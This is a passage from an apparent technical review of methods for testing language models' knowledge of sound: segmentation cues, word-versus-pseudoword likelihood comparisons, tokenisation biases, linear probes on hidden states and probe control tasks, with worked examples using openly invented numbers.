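| Small | 600,000 | about 180,000 | 17 |
| Medium | 5 million | about 500,000 | 11 |
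| Large | 19 million | about 5 million | 1 (English) |

At each point in an utterance, the model gives a probability to every phoneme that could come next and to the end of the utterance. Goriely and Buttery derive four cues from these probabilities:

- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is before it receives the next phoneme: H = −Σₓ P(x) log₂ P(x). If four phonemes are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 2 bits.
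- **Surprisal** is that of the actual next phoneme, in bits: −log₂ P(xᵢ).
- **Rank** is the position of the actual phoneme in the list of options, with the most probable first.
- **Utterance-boundary probability** is the probability the model gives to the utterance ending at that point. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so a model that has learned what the ends of utterances sound like may recognise the ends of other words.

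High values of any cue suggest a word boundary, and three rules determine where boundaries go. The peak rule places a boundary wherever the cue is higher than at both neighboring positions. The threshold rule places one wherever the cue exceeds a fixed value, and the relative rule places one wherever the cue has risen by more than a fixed amount since the previous position. The peak rule has no parameters, but the other two each have one that must be set, so Goriely and Buttery acknowledge that these two are not fully unsupervised.

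### "See a cat", with invented numbers

The utterance "see a cat" is /siːəkæt/ in phonemes, and the correct word boundaries are before /ə/ and /k/. The values below are invented for illustration. Each row gives the cues just before the phoneme.

| Next phoneme | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Rank | Utterance-boundary probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iː | 0.25 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.001 |
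| ə | 0.0625 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| k | 0.03125 | 5 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.02 |
| æ | 0.125 | 3 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.001 |
| t | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.002 |

With surprisal as the cue, the peak rule places one boundary, before /k/, and misses the one before /ə/. It can never find the boundaries on both sides of a one-phoneme word such as "a", because two neighbouring positions cannot both be peaks. A threshold of 3.5 bits finds both boundaries, while a threshold of 2.5 bits finds both but adds a false one before /æ/. The relative rule finds both if it requires a rise of at least half a bit.

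Utterance-boundary probability is high before /ə/ and drops before /k/, because people often stop after "see" but hardly ever after "a". The peak and relative rules find only the boundary before /ə/, though a low threshold of 0.01 finds both.

The score is the F1 of the boundaries, not counting the start and end of the utterance, which the training data marks. Precision is the share of proposed boundaries that are correct, recall is the share of true boundaries found, and

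F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The peak rule on surprisal has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The threshold of 2.5 bits has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.80.

### What the segmentation scores show

For each model, Goriely and Buttery report the best result among the twelve combinations of cue and rule. Utterance-boundary probability gave the best result for 17 of the 31 Tiny models, 12 of the 17 Small ones, 8 of the 11 Medium ones and the Large one. Entropy was best for the remaining Small and Medium models. Surprisal, which most probability tests use, was best for nine Tiny models and none of the larger ones. The relative rule was the most successful overall, but for English the best combination was always the peak rule with utterance-boundary probability.

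Scores rose between the Tiny and Small sets and changed little after that. Goriely and Buttery infer that about 180,000 words are enough for a model to learn word-like units, though the Small models were also slightly larger than the Tiny ones. The LSTM in BabySLM began to beat chance at a similar amount, 150,000 words.

Comparing languages is much harder. Untrained models, whose parameters are still random, reached an F1 of 20 out of 100 for Quechua and 55 for Cantonese. The reason is word length. A Quechua word in this corpus has 6.2 phonemes on average and a Cantonese word 2.4, so a boundary placed at random is far more likely to be right in Cantonese. If words have L phonemes on average, roughly one position in L is a true boundary. Someone who tossed a coin at every position would have a precision of about 1/L and a recall of 1/2, and therefore

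F1 ≈ 2 / (L + 2)

This comes to about 24 for Quechua and 45 for Cantonese on the 100-point scale, which accounts for much of the difference without any learning. Among the untrained models, the correlation between word length and F1 was −0.94. It was still −0.71 for the Tiny models and −0.79 for the Small ones. A higher score for one language than for another therefore says little about which model learned more. The fair comparison is between trained and untrained models of the same language, and there the trained models did significantly better in all 31 languages. (A probe on the models' hidden states also found word boundaries.)

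Goriely and Buttery take this as evidence of implicit phonological knowledge. The models have certainly learned something about how phonemes follow one another, but part of what they learned may be frequent words. Speech to children repeats a small vocabulary, and a model that had memorised "you", "want" and "that" as sequences would be uncertain at word boundaries without having learned any general pattern for what an English word can sound like. The answer key also follows the spaces in written text, so a model loses points if it treats "want to" as one unit or splits off the ending of "fingers", even though either division might be reasonable for speech.

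### When the sentence identifies the word

Bunzeck and Zarrieß provide the strongest evidence against relying on likelihood alone. They found that the text before a word can greatly change how well a model seems to recognise it. They took 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words and used Wuggy to make one pseudoword from each, such as "monding" from "sending". They then compared the probabilities of each word and its pseudoword in three settings: after only a space, in a real sentence that contained the word, and in a sentence where neither belonged.

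They trained small Llama models on 10 million words, some with single letters as tokens and some with word pieces from byte-pair encoding. They also tested Pythia, a family of word-piece models trained on 825 gigabytes of text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the real word, for common and rare words.

| | After a blank | In its own sentence | In an unsuitable sentence |
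|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M, word pieces | 66.6 / 62.5 | 90.5 / 85.5 | 71.4 / 77.7 |
| Pythia 1B, word pieces | 87.5 / 83.2 | 97.7 / 97.9 | 76.6 / 83.8 |
| Llama 30M, word pieces | 83.6 / 68.6 | 92.7 / 81.1 | 83.7 / 76.1 |
| Llama 0.5M, letters | 97.6 / 83.0 | 98.2 / 84.3 | 98.0 / 83.1 |
| Llama 22M, letters | 99.0 / 93.3 | 99.8 / 94.7 | 99.0 / 92.5 |

The smallest Pythia model scored 90.5% on common words when each appeared in a sentence and 66.6% when they appeared alone. A sentence raises the probability of any word that fits its grammar and meaning, so the model can rate "sending" higher because that kind of word fits there. The letter models hardly depended on this context. Without it, even the one with half a million parameters recognised common words better than a Pythia model about two thousand times its size.

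All three settings use surprisal but differ in context, although the paper's title names surprisal as the reason the weakness is hidden. The same difficulty arises when an evaluator tests a rhyme by comparing "kite" with another word at the end of a couplet, since the model may give "kite" a higher probability because the poem is about the wind.

### Length, frequency and the number of tokens

Bunzeck and Zarrieß argue that word-piece models are poor at learning words. Part of the gap may instead come from how they calculated the scores. They averaged the surprisal over a word's tokens, a common way to stop long strings from losing merely because they are long. With letter tokens, every word has exactly as many tokens as its pseudoword, so averaging changes nothing. With word pieces, the pseudoword often has more tokens, and then averaging can reverse the result. These log probabilities are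 again invented:

| | Tokens | Log probability of each token | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word | sending | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Pseudoword | mond + ing | −13, −1 | −14 | −7 |

The model ranks "sending" higher by total (−10 against −14) but "monding" higher by average (−7 against −10). Averaging halves the penalty for the improbable beginning of "monding" because the predictable ending "ing" counts as a second token. "Sending" is a single unpredictable token, so averaging doesn't reduce its penalty.

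This would explain the oddest result in the study. A word-piece GPT-2 model preferred the real word in only 35.6% of the pairs with common words, well below chance, but in 79.1% of those with rare words. A tokeniser usually keeps common words whole but tends to split rare ones, so averaging treats rare words and their pseudowords more equally. Bunzeck and Zarrieß do not report the scores without averaging, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bunzeck and colleagues' earlier study also used an averaged measure, perplexity, so its 69.0% for a word-piece model may be too low for the same reason.

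Adding up the log probabilities of a word's tokens creates the opposite bias. When Ku and Pierrehumbert did this, their models preferred the real word in 93% to 99% of the pairs where it was a single token. They attribute this to the tokenisation, since nearly any model gives such a word a high probability. The Inverted pairs may have a similar flaw, because the tokenisers turned common sequences of two or three phonemes into single tokens. A pseudoword made of common sequences may therefore need fewer tokens than a real word with the same number of phonemes.

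Frequency needs a correction of its own. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) describes one that subtracts the log probability the string would have if its words were drawn independently according to their frequencies. Studies of sentences often combine this with division by length, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses such a score:

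score(S) = [log P_model(S) − log P_unigram(S)] / |S|

Here P_unigram is the product of the token frequencies and |S| is the number of tokens. The correction suits sentences but works badly for isolated words. Without context, a model's probability for a one-token word is roughly the word's frequency, so the subtraction leaves about zero and removes the evidence that the word exists. If "mond" and "ing" have unigram log probabilities of −13 and −5, "monding" scores (−14 + 18) / 2 = 2, well above "sending".

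Matching the items in each pair closely is safer than correcting for differences afterwards. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are strongly correlated, and that the correlation weakens as their meanings diverge. Even when a word and a pseudoword match in length and sound, only the word has a meaning and a history of use, so some irrelevant influences always remain.

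An appendix to Goriely and Buttery's study shows how much tokenisation alone can change a score. A GPT-2 model trained on phonemes with byte-pair encoding scored 71.2% on the BabySLM word test. The researchers then retrained it on the same text, using the same procedure, with a tokeniser that merged phonemes where a smaller model gave a low probability to the utterance ending between them. This made tokens less likely to cross word boundaries, and the score rose to 84.4%. With a tokeniser based on entropy, the model scored 81.3%. The first score alone would have understated what a model of that design can learn from the data.

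### Comparing probabilities with human ratings

Scoring each pair as pass or fail also discards information, because people find invented words acceptable to different degrees. In the standard example from Chomsky and Halle's 1968 book on English phonology, "blick" is better than "bnick", and "bnick" is better than "bnzk", though none of them is a word. A stricter test checks whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with such judgments.

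Coleman and Pierrehumbert (1997), in *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability*, tested a grammar that assigned probabilities to the parts of syllables. Six listeners heard 116 invented words twice and decided whether each could be English. Coleman and Pierrehumbert used the grammar's probabilities to score the words in four ways, and three of the four scores correlated significantly with the listeners' decisions.

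Mayer (2025), in *Reconciling categorical and gradient models of phonotactics*, ran a much larger study in Turkish. Turkish has vowel harmony, meaning that the vowels in a word tend to agree in certain features. For example, a front vowel such as /e/ usually follows another front vowel. Eighty-five native speakers heard and read invented words of the kind a Turkish dictionary might contain, and rated each on a sliding scale. Each of the 576 words received about 28 ratings. Mayer then compared the average ratings with the scores of several simple models that used only the vowels.

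The probability model, estimated from how often each vowel follows another in 18,472 dictionary words, had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings. A grammar that rejected any word that broke vowel harmony reached 0.38. The best all-or-nothing grammar, which rejected words containing an uncommon vowel sequence, reached 0.46. Mayer built this grammar from the same probabilities and chose its cut-off to fit the ratings as well as possible. On one measure, based only on how the words were ranked, it scored slightly higher than the probability model, 0.37 to 0.36. The evidence therefore favours graded scores, though not on every measure.

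A correlation of 0.54 means that the model accounts for about 29% of the variation in the average ratings, which is a lot for a model that ignores consonants. Some of the remaining variation may have little to do with sound sequences. Needle, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2022), in *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords*, point out that long words tend to contain smaller meaningful units. A person may accept "plation" or "noment" because the endings "-ation" and "-ment" are familiar, and a language model may give them a high probability for the same reason.

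Mayer's model is a table of vowel pairs, not a neural network. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares a large language model's probabilities for invented words with human ratings of how word-like they sound. Mayer's published ratings would suit such a study because Turkish spelling represents sounds far more consistently than English spelling does. An evaluator could give the written words to an open model trained on text and test whether its probabilities match the ratings better than the vowel table does. The evaluator would still need to control for the number of tokens in each word.

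## What linear probes find in hidden states

A string's probability reflects everything that makes it likely, including its spelling, meaning and frequency. To study sound separately, an evaluator can instead try to predict a single property, such as the number of syllables in a word, from the model's hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical model that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Liao and Shi used linear probes to test six language models on rhymes, syllable counts and pronunciations. They found traces of all three and inferred that prompted tests may underestimate what models have learned about sound.

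### How to build a probe

To test, for example, whether a model's hidden states contain the number of syllables in a word, an evaluator takes a list of words with their correct counts from a pronouncing dictionary, runs each word through the model and records the hidden state at one chosen layer. A word split into several tokens has a hidden state for each token. Liao and Shi kept only the last token's hidden state, because in a model that reads from left to right no earlier token can reflect the whole input. The result is a table with one row per word and one column for each number in the hidden state. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two largest models in their study, the table has 4,096 columns.

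For a count, the probe is a regression that predicts ŷ = w · h + b. The fitting procedure looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights by an amount that depends on λ. Statisticians call this ridge regression. For a yes-or-no property such as rhyme, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability p and minimises

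−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a rhyming pair and 0 for any other. The probe classifies a pair as a rhyme if p is above 0.5.

The evaluator then tests the probe on items that were not used to fit it. Liao and Shi fitted each rhyme probe to 320 pairs. With 4,096 weights, the probe could almost certainly have separated those pairs perfectly even under random labels, so only new pairs can show whether it learned a general pattern. At each of six depths, from the embedding layer (0%) to the last layer (100%), Liao and Shi used 80% of the items for fitting and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

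For rhymes, the score is accuracy, the percentage of test pairs that the probe classifies correctly. Half the pairs rhyme, so guessing gives 50%. For regressions, the score is R², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

For example, a probe might predict 1.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.6 syllables for four words that have 1, 2, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 0.30. Guessing the average of 2 for every word gives squared errors that add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.30/2 = 0.85. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches the average guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

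### Six models and three tasks

The six models range from BERT and GPT-2, with just over 100 million parameters each, to three chat models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion. For rhyme, the models received a pair of words with no question. For syllables and pronunciation, Liao and Shi drew 2,000 words at random from a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Each cell in the table gives the scores at the embedding layer, the best of the six depths and the last layer.

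| | Rhyme, accuracy (%) | Syllables, R² | Pronunciation, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0 / 71.0 / 70.5 | .020 / .265 / .171 | .001 / .073 / .060 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 / 66.2 / 61.6 | .476 / .629 / .540 | .125 / .188 / .145 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 68.2 / 72.4 / 67.0 | .505 / .662 / .492 | .083 / .147 / .128 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 / 80.8 / 74.7 | .019 / .582 / .312 | .004 / .315 / −.092 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4 / 80.7 / 78.4 | .144 / .661 / .532 | .041 / .263 / .152 |
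| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 / 79.8 / 74.9 | .177 / .713 / .616 | .052 / .394 / .189 |

In Llama 3.1, the scores rise sharply after the embedding layer and decline towards the end:

| Depth | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Syllables, R² | .177 | .713 | .703 | .710 | .685 | .616 |
| Pronunciation, R² | .052 | .330 | .346 | .394 | .377 | .189 |

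With random vectors in place of the hidden states, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, and R² was at most .001. Nearly all the real scores are higher, so the hidden states contain something related to each property, though random vectors are a weak control because they carry no information of any kind about the words. Larger models generally scored higher, but GPT-2 did better on syllables than Mistral, which has more than fifty times as many parameters. (The text of the paper calls Mistral the best model for pronunciation, but its table shows Llama 3.1 ahead.)

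A probe with an R² of .713 for syllables can still get the count wrong for many words. If the counts in the sample have a standard deviation of 0.9, the probe's typical error is 0.9 × √(1 − 0.713), or about half a syllable. If the errors also follow a bell curve, rounding each prediction to the nearest whole number would give the right count for about 70% of the words. At the last layer, where R² is .616, the figure would be about 63%.

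The pronunciation scores are harder to interpret because of how Liao and Shi set up the task. They numbered the 39 phonemes and fitted the probe to predict the numbers in eight positions, with zeros after the end of the word. If the numbering is alphabetical, "cat" (K AE T) becomes 20, 2, 31, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Confusing /b/ (7) with the vowel of "my" (6) is then an error of only 1, while confusing /b/ with the similar sound /p/ (27) is an error of 20. The R² therefore depends on the numbering chosen. The zeros also let the probe raise its score just by predicting word length. Liao and Shi acknowledge that a probe that outputs a sequence would suit the task better, but they avoided one because it might learn the pronunciations itself and because 2,000 words are too few to train it. An R² of .394 doesn't mean that 39.4% of phonemes were correct, and a low score is only weak evidence that the model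 lacks the pronunciation.

The test words were new to the probe but not to the language model, whose training data must have contained such common words many times. A good score therefore can't show whether the model learned spelling rules or memorised each word. *Investigating LLM's Knowledge about English G2P Rules and Pronunciation with Pseudo-words*, a thesis from the same university, notes that most existing tests use real words and uses invented ones instead.

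### Rhyme scores before the model compares the words

The first column of the rhyme results points to a problem with the word pairs. At a depth of 0%, the hidden state is only the embedding of the last token, which in Llama contains nothing about the earlier words. For the pair "night" and "kite", a probe at this depth receives only "kite", which can't be used to tell whether the two words rhyme. Yet the probe for Llama 3.1 was right 72.5% of the time.

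The second words of the rhyming pairs must therefore differ from those of the other pairs. They may be shorter, or the same words may recur in several rhymes. BERT's scores suggest that length matters. In its standard set-up, BERT adds the same end marker to every input, and at the embedding layer the marker's vector depends only on its position. Liao and Shi also ran an experiment in which they separated the letters of each word with slashes, so that the marker's position depended on the number of letters in the pair. BERT's accuracy at the embedding layer was 68.6%, and it was the same with commas or dots instead of slashes. The number of letters alone seems to be enough to classify more than two thirds of the pairs correctly.

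The best Llama 3.1 score, 79.8%, is 30 points above guessing but only seven points above what a probe could score without the first word. The seven-point gap better indicates how much the model's comparison of the two words adds.

Spelling may contribute as well. Liao and Shi require rhyming words to differ in their last three letters, which excludes "procrastination" and "verification". But if one different letter is enough, the rule still admits "cat" and "hat". They don't describe how they chose the non-rhyming pairs. If those pairs seldom share any final letters, a probe could use partial spelling matches to identify rhymes.

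### Phonemes in the embeddings of a smaller Llama

Liao and Shi's pronunciation scores suggest that Llama's embeddings contain almost nothing about how words sound. McLaughlin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from a smaller Llama model, Llama 3.2 1B. Their probe uses a word's 2,048-number embedding to predict which of 44 phonemes occur in the word. They took the correct pronunciations from WikiPron, a collection extracted from Wiktionary. The probe predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of the words, compared with 42% when they fitted it to random embeddings.

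Several differences in design could explain the contrast. McLaughlin and colleagues used only single-token words, so each embedding stood for a whole word, while in Liao and Shi's study the last token of a split word stood only for its ending. The 44 separate outputs also avoided the arbitrary numbering, and the probe had an easier task because it didn't have to put the phonemes in order. "Cat", "act" and "tack" consist of the same three phonemes, so all three have the same correct output.

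The 42% score for random embeddings is suspiciously high. A random vector contains no information about a word's sound, so the probe could not predict the exact set of phonemes for 42% of unseen words. Either the test included words that the probe was trained on and had partly memorised, or the percentage measures something less strict than an exact match. The paper does not say whether training and test words were separated. The 54-point gap still suggests that the real embeddings hold relevant information, since random vectors should be no harder to memorise. But the probe might score well below 96% on new words.

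Some of that information may concern spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald had already shown that embeddings encode which letters a token contains, and a word with a "b" usually has the sound /b/. Scores on words such as "night", whose "g" and "h" are silent, would distinguish information about letters from information about sounds, but McLaughlin and colleagues do not report them.

Linear probes also provide evidence through their weights. Each phoneme has its own row of weights in the probe, and this row is a direction in the embedding space. McLaughlin and colleagues projected the 44 directions onto a few dimensions derived from a part of the model that is active when it completes a rhyme. Vowels made at the front of the mouth tended to fall on one side and those made at the back on the other. Pairs of consonants that differ only in voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), such as /b/ and /p/,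 differed in a consistent direction. A few vowels were out of place, including /ɪ/, the vowel of "kit". The probe's training labels listed only the phonemes in each word, not which phonemes resemble each other, so the pattern came from the embeddings. McLaughlin and colleagues also changed embeddings along these directions to find out whether the model uses them when it rhymes.

### Tokens that cut across syllables

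Liao and Shi suspected that tokenisation limits what models learn about sound, and devised a measure to test this. Their syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD) compares the places where the tokeniser cuts a word with its syllable boundaries. A word of n + 1 letters has n places where a cut could fall. Let bᵢ be 1 if the tokeniser cuts at place i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the same for syllables. Then

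STAD = (1/n) Σᵢ |bᵢ − cᵢ|

"Musical" has seven letters, so there are six places where a boundary can fall. Its syllables, mu|si|cal, have boundaries after the second and fourth letters, while the tokeniser's pieces, mus|ical, have one after the third. The two divisions differ at three of the six places, so the distance is 0.5.

A word can also be misaligned when the tokeniser doesn't split it. If the tokeniser kept "musical" whole, it would miss two syllable boundaries, giving a distance of 2/6, or 0.33. The misaligned group therefore mixes words that the tokeniser splits in the wrong place with long words that it leaves whole, and these could cause different difficulties for a model.

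For each model, Liao and Shi collected 1,000 words with a distance of 0 (aligned) and 1,000 with a distance above 0.25 (misaligned), and fitted separate probes to the two groups. In Llama 3.1, the best R² for syllables was .939 for aligned words and .789 for misaligned ones. For pronunciation, the best scores were .387 and .349. Probes on the two Llamas, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo did significantly better on aligned words in the layers after the first fifth. Mistral showed the same difference for syllables but no clear pattern for pronunciation, and BERT showed no clear pattern on either task.

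The large gap on syllables may not show that hidden states encode sound, because an aligned word has exactly as many tokens as syllables and a probe could succeed by recovering the token count. R² also depends on how much syllable counts vary within a group, which probably explains why even the misaligned words scored higher than the .713 for the general sample. The smaller gap for pronunciation depends less directly on token counts.

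Liao and Shi conjecture that words shared between languages are prone to misalignment. "Musical" has relatives such as *muzikál* in Czech and *mjuzikl* in Croatian, and they suggest that such varied spellings in the training text lead the tokeniser to cut words in odd places. In CogNet, a database of related words across languages, the misaligned words had more relatives on average for every tokeniser they examined. However, word length could produce the same pattern. A one-syllable word that the tokeniser keeps whole is always aligned, while long words of Latin origin have many boundaries to miss and many relatives in other languages. Liao and Shi acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational and that other factors may contribute.

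### Splitting words into letters

They came closer to an experiment on tokenisation when they inserted the slashes. With "boy" written as b/o/y, the model receives each letter as a separate token. The accuracy of the rhyme probes rose in almost every layer beyond the embeddings. The best scores of each model were:

| | Ordinary spelling | With slashes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.2 | 79.1 |
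| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.4 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 85.1 |

Commas and dots worked about as well. Liao and Shi also tested two versions of ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte without grouping letters into larger tokens. The version with 300 million parameters reached 80.1% and the one with 580 million reached 81.0%, about the same as Llama and Mistral with ordinary spelling.

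The older and smaller models gained most. They may have learned less about how their tokens are spelled and so benefit more from separate letters. The uneven lengths of the word pairs may also contribute, since one token per letter makes the number of letters easier to recover. In Llama 3.1, however, accuracy with slashes rose from 56.3% at the embedding layer, where the probe has only the final letter, to 85.1% one fifth of the way up the layers. The latter figure is well above the 68.6% that BERT's probe seems to have achieved from length alone, so the model must have extracted something more from the letters, whether similarities of spelling or of sound.

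The slashes also change what the probe measures. The model can derive the pronunciation of "boy" from separate letters in the input, whereas with the ordinary token it has to rely on what it learned in training about the word's spelling or pronunciation. The higher score therefore reflects what the model can do with a spelled-out word rather than what it has stored about the ordinary token.

### Does a peak in the middle layers count against prompts?

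The probes mostly did best in layers between 20% and 60% of the way through the model. Liao and Shi infer from this that prompted tests may underestimate language models' phonological knowledge, and they cite Hu and Levy in support. The reasoning seems to be that a model produces its answer from the last layer, where less information about sound remains.

But a model that answered every rhyme question correctly could show the same peak. It would need the pronunciations in its middle layers to compare them. After that, it would need only the result of the comparison, and by the last layer only the word "True" or "False", so the details of the pronunciation could fade without affecting the answer.

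The input also contained no question. After "night" and "kite", the last layer predicts the text that comes next, which seldom depends on whether the two words rhyme. A decline under these conditions does not show what the later layers would do with the same information if the model had to judge the rhyme.

For rhyme, the decline is also modest. In Llama 3.1, the drop from 79.8% to 74.9% is about four pairs in each test set of 80. In Llama 3, accuracy fell to 70.5% at a depth of 80% but recovered to 78.4% at the last layer, close to its peak. Some declines are much larger, such as Mistral's on syllables, from .582 to .312. But a linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can recover. If a later layer encodes the same information in a more complicated form, the probe's score falls even though the information is still present.

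The peak alone does not show that prompted tests underestimate a model's knowledge. To test that claim, an evaluator has to compare probe results with prompted answers on the same items.

### Probes and prompts on the same words

Liao and Shi had the material for such a comparison, since they also gave the three tasks as prompts to Mistral and the two Llama models, using the same words. These prompts avoid some of the problems with PhonologyBench. The syllable question concerns a single word, so the model doesn't have to add up a sentence, and the pronunciation prompt lists all 39 ARPAbet symbols. For two of the three tasks, however, the probe and the prompt have different scores:

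| | Score for the probe | Score for the prompted answer | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Share of pairs correct | Share of pairs correct | Yes |
| Syllables | R² | Share of exact counts | Only after rounding the probe's predictions |
| Pronunciation | R² on phoneme numbers | Phoneme error rate | No |

The phoneme error rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the answer into the reference, divided by the number of phonemes in the reference. A model that writes K EY T for "cat" makes one error in three phonemes. No formula converts this rate into an R² on arbitrary phoneme numbers. For syllables, an evaluator who has the probe's predictions could round them and count the exact matches. The 70% estimate for Llama 3.1 above is only a rough substitute, because it assumes a spread of syllable counts.

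Rhyme is the remaining task, and even there the comparison favours the probe. The probe learns from 320 labelled pairs, so it can exploit their uneven lengths and adapt to the paper's definition of a rhyme. The prompted model gets no examples, only a prompt that defines rhyming words as having "the same ending sound". This is looser than the perfect rhyme in the answer key, since "singing" and "running" could count.

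Liao and Shi's method of generating answers puts prompting at a further disadvantage. The model picked its words partly at random, with a temperature of 0.8 (the temperature sets how strongly the choice favours probable words). If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, it still answers wrongly about 15% of the time at this temperature, whereas a probe with the same probabilities would always choose the correct answer.

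A fairer test would use new pairs in which rhymes and non-rhymes have the same lengths and similar spellings. It would include some labelled examples in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" instead of using a random choice between them. If the probe then correctly classified many pairs that the model got wrong, the hidden states would contain information that the model's answers don't show. The model could also outperform the probe, because the hidden state after two bare words may hold less information about rhyme than the model can compute when given a question.

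When Liao and Shi prompted the models, they transcribed words and counted syllables considerably better if tokens and syllables were aligned. The probes had also done better on aligned words. On rhyme, putting slashes between letters raised the probes' accuracy but did not reliably improve the models' answers. This is better evidence of a gap than the middle-layer peak, since the same change to the same words affected the two measures differently. It is not conclusive, because the probe could benefit from the number of letters, and because a model asked about b/o/y must also recognise the letters as a word. Liao and Shi conclude that finer tokenisation is not enough to improve the answers.

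### Fine-tuning on phonetic transcriptions

Liao and Shi then tried to improve the answers by training Llama 3.1 to write transcriptions. Of their 4,200 training examples, 3,000 were general. In these, they marked up to two words in an ordinary question and put the IPA transcriptions of those words at the start of the answer. One answer, to an arithmetic problem about falling leaves, begins with the pronunciations of "every" and "leaves" and then solves the problem. The other 1,200 examples demonstrated a procedure for each of the three phonology tasks. To judge a rhyme, the model writes both words in IPA and compares their endings. To count syllables, it lists the vowels in the transcription and counts them. To produce ARPAbet, it converts the IPA symbols one by one.

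Low-rank adaptation leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The model tuned this way did better than the original on all three tasks when tested on words absent from its training examples. Its scores fell slightly on two other tests, from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on 12 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

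The training examples contained roughly 4,400 transcriptions, probably with many repeats of common words. They may have taught the model some spelling rules, but English spelling is too irregular for such rules to give the sound of every new word. The model probably already had much of the information it needed for the new words, and the training taught it to write that information down and use it. This is more direct evidence than the layer scores that the original answers understated what the model had learned.

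The experiment does not show which part of the training helped. The examples taught the model the answer format, the ARPAbet notation and a step-by-step procedure all at once. Liao and Shi did not train a second model on the same questions with plain answers, which would have separated the effect of practice at the task from the effect of using transcriptions. They also do not report probe scores for the tuned model, so it is unclear whether training changed its hidden states or only taught it to use them better.

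## Controls that show whether a probe's result is about sound

Liao and Shi's probes did better with a model's hidden states than with random vectors. That rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the model has learned about sound. A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task from its labelled examples. It may also rely on something in the hidden states that correlates with sound, such as spelling or word length. The second problem is hard to avoid in English, because words that sound alike usually have similar spellings.

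### Random labels as a test of the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can label parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by memorising words. If hidden states let a probe recognise the word "walk", it can learn from its training examples that "walk" is usually a verb. It can then tag the word correctly in new sentences even if the language model has learned no grammar.

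Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, one of 45, and keeps it wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No language model can have learned these tags from text, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

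The probes used hidden states from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network could have got most of its score by memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

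Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that probes can identify words more easily from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score reflects only the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Hidden states identify the word, so a tag that depends only on the word is partly available from them.

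Phonology poses a more basic difficulty, because the control works only if the same words occur in the training and test data, and phonology probes usually test new words. A probe can only guess the random tag of a word that was not in its training data. Liao and Shi, as a control, gave every word or pair its own random label. Test scores fell to chance, and they concluded that their probes cannot memorise arbitrary labels. But any probe would score at chance on that test, including one that had memorised every training label. The test can reveal a fault, such as test items that leaked into the training data, but it cannot show how flexible the probe is.

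A control for new words has to assign random labels by something the words share. For instance, every word ending in "ht" could get one label and every word ending in "te" another. If a probe learned these labels as easily as rhymes, the hidden states would make spelling at least as accessible as sound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for hidden states from a model's written reasoning. The property its probes predicted was more common early in the reasoning, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which shows whether the probe can distinguish states by anything except position.

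### Measuring effort in bits

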